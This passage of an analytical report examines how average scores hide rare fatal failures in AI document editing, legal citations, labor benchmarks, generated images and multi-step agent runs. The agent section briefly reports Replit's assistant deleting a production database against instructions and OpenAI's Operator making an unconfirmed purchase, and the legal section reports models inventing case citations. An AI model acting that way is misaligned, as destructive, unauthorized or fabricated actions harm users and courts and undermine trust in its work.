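Critical failures account for more than 80% of the loss for every model. Small errors cause about the same loss in strong and weak models, which fits the researchers' conclusion that better models mainly have fewer critical failures and have them later. Part of the similarity may be an artefact, though, because small errors can do little further damage to a document that GPT 4o has already ruined.

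The average therefore describes hardly any of the documents. About 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no critical failure. If small errors affected all its runs equally, the documents from those runs would have scored about 97, and the rest would have averaged about 54. A user who saw only the mean of 81 would expect moderate damage every time, but the actual risk is a roughly two-in-five chance of severe damage.

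Critical failures also cluster. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed critically in 6.5% of first round trips. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 49% of runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 38% did. Some documents are presumably harder than others. The edits also repeat once a run has used them all, and a model that has handled an edit safely once may well do so again.

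Laban and colleagues define a critical failure by the size of the loss, not by its consequences, so it differs from a fatal defect. A wrong date in one of 60 equally weighted claims would lower the deal memo's score by 1.7 points, far below the ten-point threshold for a critical failure. They call a model ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 interactions, and the memo with the wrong date would meet that standard at 98.3%.

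Even by that standard, Python programming was the only field in which most models were ready, with 17 of the 19 meeting the standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better with code and other highly structured text than with ordinary prose, and better with local changes than with edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging.

The kind of damage also changed as models improved. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly kept items in place but got them wrong. The leading models did less damage overall, but a larger share of it was harder to spot. A treasurer would probably notice that a ledger had shrunk by half, but could easily miss some wrong amounts in a ledger of the usual length.

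### Document size, length of work and tools

In a separate experiment with GPT 5.4, documents of 1,000 tokens kept 91.4% of their content after 20 interactions, while documents of 10,000 tokens kept 59.9%. The shorter documents lost the equivalent of about 86 tokens each and the longer ones about 4,000, so a tenfold increase in length led to nearly 50 times as much damage.

Short tests can understate the effect of document size. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Similarly, removing distractors raised its score by 0.4 points after two interactions and 6.3 points after 20. Short tests can also mislead a buyer choosing between models. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart at the end.

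When the researchers extended the work to 100 interactions for four models, the damage slowed but never stopped. GPT 5.4 ended below 60%.

Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse than without them, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. With these tools, a model can search and replace a phrase without rewriting the whole document, but the models often rewrote whole files. GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits and GPT 4.1 for only 10%. Working with tools also made the models read two to five times as much text, and long inputs tend to make models less accurate.

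This is weak evidence against tools in general. The researchers describe their software as basic, and they left out tasks that a short program could do on its own, such as sorting a spreadsheet. A well-designed agent that changes only the text it needs to edit could do much better.

The scores are probably out of date. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, and the leading companies have since replaced the study's three best models. An evaluator who repeats the experiment with newer models should report the share of runs with a critical failure alongside the mean score.

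### Citations to cases that do not exist

In a court filing, a lawyer supports each legal argument by citing earlier decisions. Language models sometimes invent these decisions, with plausible names, dates and quotations. One invented decision can discredit the whole filing, even if it supports only a minor argument.

This happens because a false citation is evidence about how the lawyer worked. Suppose one filing in ten comes from a lawyer who never checks the AI's citations, and a fifth of the citations in those filings are false. In the other filings, one citation in 1,000 is false. Before checking any citations, a judge should expect about 2% of those in a filing to be false. If the judge looks up one at random and the case does not exist, there is a 96% chance that the lawyer checked none of the citations. The judge should then expect about 19% of the remaining citations to be false,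 so someone has to check them all.

A misspelt name in a citation would not cast the same doubt on a filing, because careful lawyers make spelling mistakes too. The wrong date in the deal memo is fatal because the board will act on it, even if every other claim in the memo deserves trust. The Deloitte Australia report contained invented references and a fabricated court quotation. As with the filings, a reader who finds one fabrication has reason to doubt the report's other references and quotations.

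*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a January ruling in which Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court warned that mistakes in AI-assisted briefs waste the other side's and the court's time and money, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one US state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate.

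Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of these cases. It listed 1,352 in an April 2026 copy and about 1,600 in June. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill (2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had invented. An opponent's accusation is not normally enough. The total therefore leaves out every false citation that nobody noticed, and it depends partly on people sending in examples. It also can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain a false citation, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. The rise since April could reflect more errors, more use of AI, or more checking by judges and opponents.

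An invented case is one of the easier defects to find, since anyone with access to a legal database can look it up. A real case that does not support the argument, like the one in Alexander's example, takes longer to find because someone has to read it. Connecting a model to a legal database helps with the first problem more than the second but eliminates neither. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that leading research tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

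### Preferred work and accepted work

Lawyers and accountants can check many claims against a source. For work such as a sales quote or a product video, evaluators more often ask a professional to judge the work as a whole. Two well-known benchmarks do this in different ways.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of how well AI does everyday work from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. For each task, experts compare an AI's work with a human professional's, say which they prefer or call it a tie, and explain why in writing. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer from a price list.

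The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, reviewers judge whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three people review each project and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

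Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two benchmarks for Epoch AI:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Typical work | Research, writing and office documents | Design, video, 3D models and audio |
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
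| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The 74% figure is for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose work the experts preferred in 60% of cases and considered equal in another 14%. The 4% figure is for Claude Opus 4.6.

Asking whether experts prefer AI work is similar to asking whether they would accept it, since both questions use a professional's work as the standard and count a tie as a success. Much of the gap between the results probably comes from the kind of work tested, because models were much better at writing than at animation or 3D modelling. Early agents on the Remote Labor Index also had poor tools and only an hour for each project. The gap is therefore not good evidence that experts prefer AI work they would never accept.

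The Remote Labor Index measures both acceptance and preference on the same projects, so the two can be compared properly. Scale Labs asks reviewers whether a client would accept each project. It also shows them two AI versions and asks which is closer to completion and which is better overall, then converts the answers into an Elo score, a rating system borrowed from chess. Reviewers can prefer one version even when neither is usable. At the benchmark's launch, newer models consistently had higher Elo scores than older ones, but no agent completed more than 2.5% of projects acceptably.

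The two measures can also diverge when an AI's work is compared with a person's. If 30 of an AI's 100 memos contain a fatal error, and an expert prefers the AI's memo except in the 15 cases where they notice the error, the AI wins 85 comparisons although only 70 of its memos are usable. Preference can also understate how many memos are usable, because a plain memo with every fact right may lose each comparison to a more elegant one and still meet the client's needs.

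How closely experts inspect the work therefore matters a lot. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how either benchmark gets its experts to judge the work as a paying customer would, rather than by its appearance.

In one project from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model of the room was malformed and had no surface textures. A reviewer would have to open the model to discover this.

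An AI judge had trouble with this kind of inspection. The Center for AI Safety set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, as human reviewers had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so, like an Elo score, it could track progress but not measure how much of the work was usable.

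The human verdicts also need some caution. Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two reviewers who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The agreement rate on projects that at least one reviewer accepted would be more useful.

### Why clients would refuse the work

Scale Labs sorted the failed projects by the reason for failure. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some projects failed for several reasons.

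| Reason | Share of failed projects |
|---|---|
| Poor quality, such as childlike drawings | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work, such as missing files or a video that stops early | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% |

The largest group is work that was weak throughout, which almost any score would have caught. The other three could include good work with one fatal defect. A missing file can make an otherwise finished project useless, and so can a window that changes position from one picture to the next. But the categories do not record how good the rest of each project was, so they cannot show how often a single defect ruined otherwise good work. They also describe early agents, and the proportions may have changed as overall quality improved.

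The best automation rate has risen quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a best rate of 2.5%, and by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) reports that Anthropic's published comparisons in November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a rate of 41.3%, with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

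Better models account for only part of the improvement. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center says this review improved results, so some earlier failures evidently came from faults that an agent could fix once they were pointed out.

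The success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. It should have fallen steeply if every hour of human work added the same number of chances to make a fatal mistake. Hours of human work are evidently a poor measure of how many chances an AI has to go wrong. For example, models can produce in a few minutes some digital art that takes a person many hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

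GDPval has no equally recent score for comparison. The news site EconoTimes (October 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval figure when it released GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two new ones in its title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. With averages near 65%, much of the shortfall could be ordinary weakness across the whole task, so these results are weak evidence of how often one defect spoiled work that was otherwise good enough.

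## Images and video with one visible fault

Suppose a hotel asks an AI system for a picture of a receptionist for its website. The light is natural and the detail is sharp, but the hand on the counter has six fingers. The hotel can't use the picture, because visitors would notice the hand and wonder what else on the site is fake. A melted face or a misspelt sign would do the same damage. People are very sensitive to small errors in faces, hands and bodies, as Li, Shi and colleagues note in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026).

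Such faults can be tiny. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a hand that covers 0.5% of the area takes up about 5,200 pixels, the same as a square 72 pixels wide. *DIAMOND* (2026), which presents a method for reducing faults, reports that every picture in a set of animal pictures from the generator FLUX.1-dev had a fault, but on average only 0.46% of the pixels were faulty.

Average ratings can hide these failures. *ImagenWorld* (2026), a benchmark, uses human raters and a five-point scale, where 5 means no visible faults, 3 means minor faults in a usable picture, and 1 means faults that ruin it. In a set of pictures that averages 3, half could have no visible faults and half could be ruined.

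### What the common measures average

The simplest measure is pixel error, the average squared difference between a picture and a correct version of it. Suppose a bad hand covers 0.5% of the picture, its pixels are wrong by 50 brightness levels out of 255, and all the other pixels are perfect. The average is then 0.005 × 50² = 12.5. Changing every pixel by 3.5 levels would give about the same error, but hardly anyone would notice the change.

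Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two pictures through a small window that moves across both. At each position,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)),

where μ is the mean brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two pictures, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that keep the denominator away from zero. Identical windows score 1, and the final score is usually the mean over all positions. Li, Shi and colleagues built more than 10,000 pairs of pictures that differ mainly in one damaged body part. SSIM averaged 0.532 inside the damaged regions and 0.983 outside them. With those values, a fault covering 0.5% of the receptionist's picture would lower its mean SSIM from 0.983 to 0.980.

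Both measures need a correct version for comparison, and a picture made from a text description has none. Developers therefore often use Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its content, and

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those numbers for the real (r) and generated (g) pictures. Lower is better. FID gives no score for a single picture, so it can't identify the one with six fingers. The CLIP score does apply to single pictures, but it measures how well a picture matches its description, and a receptionist with six fingers still matches "a smiling receptionist at a hotel desk".

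In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) retrained FLUX.1-dev to make fewer structural faults. A detector not used in training found no fault in 42.2% of the original model's pictures and 74.8% of the retrained model's. The retraining barely changed FID (18.42 to 18.35) or the CLIP score (32.15 to 32.22). When they instead repainted the faulty areas of the original pictures, the fault-free share rose to 68.2%, but FID worsened to 21.64.

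The paper warrants some caution because its benchmark scores for the video generator Seedance 1.0 Pro are identical to those *MagicMirror* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported for a different model, Seedream 3.0. The FID comparison comes from a separate test.

### Misspelt words

Scores for the text in a picture can also hide faults. *UltraText Bench* (2026) uses an AI judge to score how accurate the text is and whether all of it is present, then averages the two scores. One picture got 10 out of 100 for accuracy and 100 for completeness, so its text fidelity score was 55. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) has people mark each word separately. Their marks varied less than when they gave one verdict on the whole text, but a six-word sign with one misspelling still gets 83%.

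*WeGenBench* (2026) includes a stricter score that gives credit only for perfect text. The score relies on text-reading software, which sometimes splits a correct line in an unexpected place, causing the line to be marked wrong.

The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that leading models get 83% to 87% of words right in pictures with two to five separate pieces of text, and that accuracy falls as the number of pieces grows. If each word had an 85% chance of being right and errors were independent, only 44% of five-word signs would be entirely correct.

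### Giving the worst regions more weight

An evaluator can make a small fault count for more by changing how the local scores combine, much as weakest-link scores do for the sections of a memo. Moorthy and Bovik (2009), in *Visual Importance Pooling for Image Quality Assessment*, started from the hypothesis that people mark a picture down heavily for even a few poor regions. They sorted the local SSIM scores, gave extra weight to the lowest *p*% and left the others alone. As a weighted mean, the rule is

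score = (r × sum of the lowest p% + sum of the rest) / (r × number in the lowest p% + number in the rest),

where *r* is the extra weight. They tried weights of up to 8,000 and found that *p* worked best at about 6. With *r* in the thousands, the score is almost exactly the mean of the lowest 6%.

In the receptionist's picture, the lowest 6% would include the whole hand, plus sound areas making up 5.5% of the picture. The score would fall from 0.983 to 0.945, which is 17 times the drop in the ordinary mean, but 0.945 still looks like the score of a good picture. Setting *p* to 0.5 would lower the score to 0.53, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance how large a fault will be.

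Moorthy and Bovik's method agreed with human ratings better than the plain average did on LIVE, a set of 982 pictures damaged by compression, noise, blur or transmission errors. They chose the method's settings, *p* and *r*, using part of the same set, so the improvement may be smaller on other pictures. Blur and compression also tend to affect an area much larger than one hand.

A more serious weakness is that the lowest local scores may come from plain surfaces, where SSIM is unreliable because there is little pattern to compare. Suppose the wall behind the desk should be perfectly smooth but has a faint grain, with a standard deviation of 7 brightness levels. With the usual constants, SSIM gives the wall about 0.54, nearly as low as the hand's score. If the wall fills a tenth of the picture, it makes up almost all of the lowest 6%, and repairing the hand would raise the score by only about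 0.001.

### Marking where the fault is

Researchers have also asked people to mark the faults directly, then trained models on the marks. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks* (2023) has pixel-by-pixel labels for 10,168 pictures. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) used a quicker method. Annotators clicked on each fault, and each click marked a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the picture's height. On a square picture, one disc covers 0.8% of the area, which is more than the receptionist's whole hand covers.

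Two projects focused on the human body. *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024) labelled faults in pictures from SDXL, Midjourney and two versions of DALL-E. *Is this Generated Person Existed in Real-world?* (2024) labelled missing and extra body parts in frames of AI-generated video.

Newer collections are larger or more detailed. *MagicMirror* has human labels for 343,269 pictures, though most give only the type of fault, not its position. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, had annotators outline every fault in 3,035 pictures from 13 generators. Three people worked on each picture in turn to catch faults the others had missed.

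Li, Gao and colleagues collected 600,000 pictures and had two people independently draw boxes around the faults in each. On average, 79% of the area boxed by either person was boxed by both. Their agreement on the type of fault had a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People agree less when the pictures are harder to judge. For *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to look for faulty hands in 600 pictures from three collections. Kappa averaged 0.64 between pairs of people, and the majority vote found only 62% of the faults that the collections' own annotators had labelled. People disagreed most about hands that were small, blurred or partly hidden. But raters were almost always right on the pictures in *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), because that benchmark includes only faults that are easy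 to see and describe.

Fault maps are also useful in training. When Li, Gao and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with one reward for the whole picture, the share of fault-free pictures rose only from 42.2% to 44.5%, and FID worsened to 24.50. The reward did not indicate which part of the picture to change. The version that reached 74.8% subtracted a penalty only in and around the boxes where a detector had found a fault.

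### Detectors on newer pictures

*ArtifactLens* gives a general-purpose AI model close-up crops of each person in a picture, along with labelled examples, and asks about one kind of fault at a time. It flags the picture if the model finds a fault in any crop. Across five test sets, this method raised the share of faulty pictures that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught from 43.5% to 90.6%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, fell from 81.7% to 75.5%.

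Those figures are less impressive than they look, because 65% to 71% of the pictures in each set were faulty. The system's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faults caught, was 0.82, while a program that flagged every picture would score about 0.81.

The detector that Li, Gao and colleagues trained has a similar problem. They report that it caught 80.1% of faulty pictures with 86.6% precision, on a test set of 1,185 faulty pictures and 198 clean ones. At those rates, it would also have flagged about 148 of the clean pictures, or three-quarters of them.

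*SalArt-VQA* is more informative because it reports results on clean pictures separately. It has 475 faulty pictures, mostly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein, and 356 real photographs of similar scenes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked each model whether a picture had a fault, which part it affected, which box contained it and what was wrong.

| Model | Faulty pictures flagged | Real photographs passed | All four answers right on faulty pictures |
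|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |

If one picture in ten were faulty, only 18% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flags would be correct. Flash Lite's flags would be correct 58% of the time, but it would miss one fault in six. Newer models have replaced all four models. A detector may also behave differently on clean AI pictures than on real photographs.

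### One bad second of video

In a video, a fault's share of the pixels depends on how long it lasts as well as how much of the frame it covers. If the receptionist has six fingers for one second of a ten-second clip and the fault covers 0.5% of the frame, viewers would still remember the hand even though the fault takes up only 0.05% of all the pixels.

Suppose an evaluator scores each frame, and sound frames get 0.95 while frames with the bad hand get 0.30. The result depends on how the evaluator combines the scores:

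| Score | 10-second clip | 60-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all frames | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of frames | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Mean of the worst second | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Spatio-Temporal Quality Pooling Accounting for Transient Severe Impairments and Egomotion* (Park, Seshadrinathan and colleagues, 2011) presents a way to combine scores over both area and time, because severe local faults strongly affect how people judge a whole video. Using the worst second is also safer than using the worst frame, because at 24 frames a second, one wrongly scored frame is averaged with 23 others.

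Scoring a video frame by frame misses faults that exist only between frames. If a receptionist walks behind a pillar in a blue jacket and comes out in a green one, every frame may look perfect. An evaluator has to compare frames or watch the clip to catch the change.

### How often pictures still have faults

Published fault rates vary widely even for a single model. In *MagicMirror*, human annotators found faults in 37.0% of the pictures from FLUX.1-dev. Li, Gao and colleagues' independent detector flagged 58.2% of the pictures the model made from 1,000 descriptions of people, and the rate was 100% in the animal set from *DIAMOND*. Much of the variation probably comes from the choice of subjects and from who or what judged the pictures. Other models' rates in *MagicMirror* included 42.1% for Midjourney and 60.4% for Stable Diffusion 3.

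Wang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on 800 descriptions of people, animals and objects. Their automatic detector flagged about 37% of the pictures as faulty. On a separate test, the detector caught 64% of faulty pictures, and 78% of its flags were correct. If it was equally accurate here, about 45% of the GPT-image-1 pictures were faulty.

None of these rates covers the newest generators. Zhang, Sun and colleagues show a picture from ChatGPT Image 2 that looks plausible overall but has several local faults, which shows only that such faults still occur. They also kept 356 faulty pictures out of about 13,000 from other recent generators. The 3% they kept is not the fault rate, because they discarded other faulty pictures that were too complex for their questions.

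Li, Shi and colleagues offer a simple whole-output measure that evaluators could apply to newer models. An AI judge checks pictures made from 500 descriptions and fails any with an anatomical fault, however small. The judge agreed with people in 82% of cases, so small differences between generators' scores would be weak evidence that one is better.

### Repainting the fault

Once someone has noticed a sixth finger in an image, fixing it can take little effort. In local repainting, or *inpainting*, the user marks the hand and a model fills in that area to match its surroundings. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of producing a normal hand, four attempts will produce at least one in 94% of cases. Generating a whole new picture might fix the hand but introduce a fault in the face.

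Automatic repair is less dependable. In a test by Li, Gao and colleagues, repainting fixed the equivalent of 45% of the faulty pictures. *GenShield* (2026) reports that automatic correction may leave part of the fault, add a new one, change the content or lose detail. The researchers had experts discard such results. Zhang, Sun and colleagues even used repainting to create 119 of their faulty pictures from ones without the fault.

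Repainting a marked area can also alter the rest of the picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) attributes this mainly to the models compressing and reconstructing the whole picture, which slightly changes pixels far from the marked area. Software can restore the original pixels outside that area, but this may leave a visible edge.

A test of image repairs has to check the rest of the picture as well as the fault. *Efficient Scene-Text Refinement via Pixel-Space Grouped Image Generation* (2026) checks both in 1,034 pictures with 2,638 pieces of text to repair.

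## Agent runs in which one step goes wrong

An AI agent's output is a series of actions, and each action changes what the next one has to work with. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customers from its database, which takes 40 actions. At the twelfth, the agent mistakes two people with the same name for one customer. It then merges their orders, emails one of them a bill for both, and deletes the other's account. Each of these later actions makes sense given the state of the database, but all of them are wrong.

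Some of this damage is easier to undo than the rest. An employee can separate the orders by hand. Nobody can unsend the bill, though an apology may be enough. The company can restore the account only if it has a backup.

Replit's AI assistant, mentioned earlier, made this kind of mistake when it deleted a production database (the live data behind a working service) despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues also cite Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Instructions make such actions less likely, but preventing them entirely requires withholding the agent's permission to delete or pay.

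To score such harm, Rabanser and colleagues have an AI judge look for broken rules in each run and rate the worst violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Then

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity in those runs).

Rabanser and colleagues' safety score is 0.99 for an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of its runs, and also for an agent that exposes private data in 1% of its runs, if the judge gives that the highest severity. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes, but the safety score is also an average and has the same weakness. The counts they publish for each level of severity are more useful. In their tests on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, newer models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation.

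### How many steps an agent can take

The formula for flawless outputs also gives the length of run that an agent can manage. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects a mistake, then the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H the horizon length.

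| Success rate required for the whole run | Steps if p = 0.99 | Steps if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 693 |
| 80% | 22 | 223 |
| 90% | 10 | 105 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 |

Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the possible runs ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. The table also shows that runs must be much shorter to meet a stricter standard. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can take 693 steps if its user accepts failure half the time, but only ten if the user needs 99% of runs to succeed.

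### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is easy. The model gets a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must be a mistake in carrying out the instructions.

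The first test covered seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15, which implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% or less per turn. At a steady 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Models stayed close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, but they struggled when they had to do both while keeping track of the total.

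The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its own previous total, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns count as failures.

The decline could have come from the conversation's length or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, most models did worse than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Length hurt larger models less, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and using larger models did not solve this. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to language models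 learning to produce likely continuations of a text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that the training may have made the models less likely to match the text so far. Another possible reason is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked through each turn from scratch.

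Other remedies helped less. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps were still vulnerable. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, since the checks took up space in the conversation and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped, but this works here because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. Removing earlier turns would be less safe for an agent editing a large program, since its next edit may depend on earlier changes.

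Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Even the largest models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. When models could reason, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and get the right total at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps. All these models date from 2025 and have successors.

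### Errors that follow the first error

Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's runs failed so early, because the record contains no mistakes for the model to imitate before the first error. A long conversation or a hard step can make that first error more likely, but later errors only worsen an output that is already ruined.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps with a 1% chance of error at each. Its runs are flawless 36.6% of the time and contain one error on average. Now suppose the first error raises the risk at every later step to 10%. The average rises to 4.3 errors, but 36.6% of runs are still flawless. An evaluator who looked only at the average would find that 95.7% of steps were correct, raise 0.957 to the 100th power, and wrongly conclude that about 1% of runs were flawless.

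Self-conditioning matters more when the agent could still correct the run. If the customer-database agent notices at step 15 that it has merged two different people, it can separate their orders before it sends a bill or deletes an account. An agent that repeats its mistakes is less likely to notice the error and does more damage in the meantime. The measure Sinha and colleagues use counts only flawless runs, not corrected ones, so it can't show how often an agent would recover this way.

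They also looked for the pattern in more realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that self-conditioning resembled 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step went wrong first, and an agent may also repeat itself because the task is too hard for it.

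### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Steps in real tasks vary in size and difficulty, so METR measures task length in human working time. Its 50% horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. The success rate on longer or shorter tasks depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for each minute of human work. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

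A constant failure rate fitted METR's data about as well as the curve METR used, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks half the time, so at a constant failure rate it would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time. METR's estimate for the 80% level was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error.

People's success rates fell more slowly than the constant-rate model predicts, from about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks to more than 20% on 12-hour tasks. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. His own rule requires squaring the rate instead, which gives 0.4%, so the difference between people and the model is even larger than he suggests. He thought this might be because people are better at correcting earlier failures, or because the data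 mixed people of different ability.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a *Weibull* curve to METR's data. In terms of the 50% horizon, T₅₀, the curve is

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k),

where *t* is the length of the task. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls over the course of a task if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard rate throughout, but *k* had hardly changed. A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, so what persuaded Ord was that every model deviated in the same direction by a statistically significant amount.

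Jacob Hilton offers a different mechanism in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. A longer task is more likely to contain an especially hard part, and in Hilton's model the hardest part decides the result. The task draws random numbers in proportion to its length, the agent draws random numbers in proportion to its ability, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest number. This gives

P(success) = T₅₀ / (T₅₀ + t).

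This is METR's curve with its slope fixed at 1. When Hilton let the slope vary, the fitted values for AI models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little below 1, which could be explained by errors in measuring task length. The value for people was 0.56. Hilton acknowledges that neither mechanism is complete, because a constant hazard rate leaves out recovery from small errors and Hilton's own model leaves out failures on the easier parts. Ord replied that he would prefer to multiply the chances of passing a series of parts that vary in difficulty, and that he saw the constant rate as a first approximation for others to improve on.

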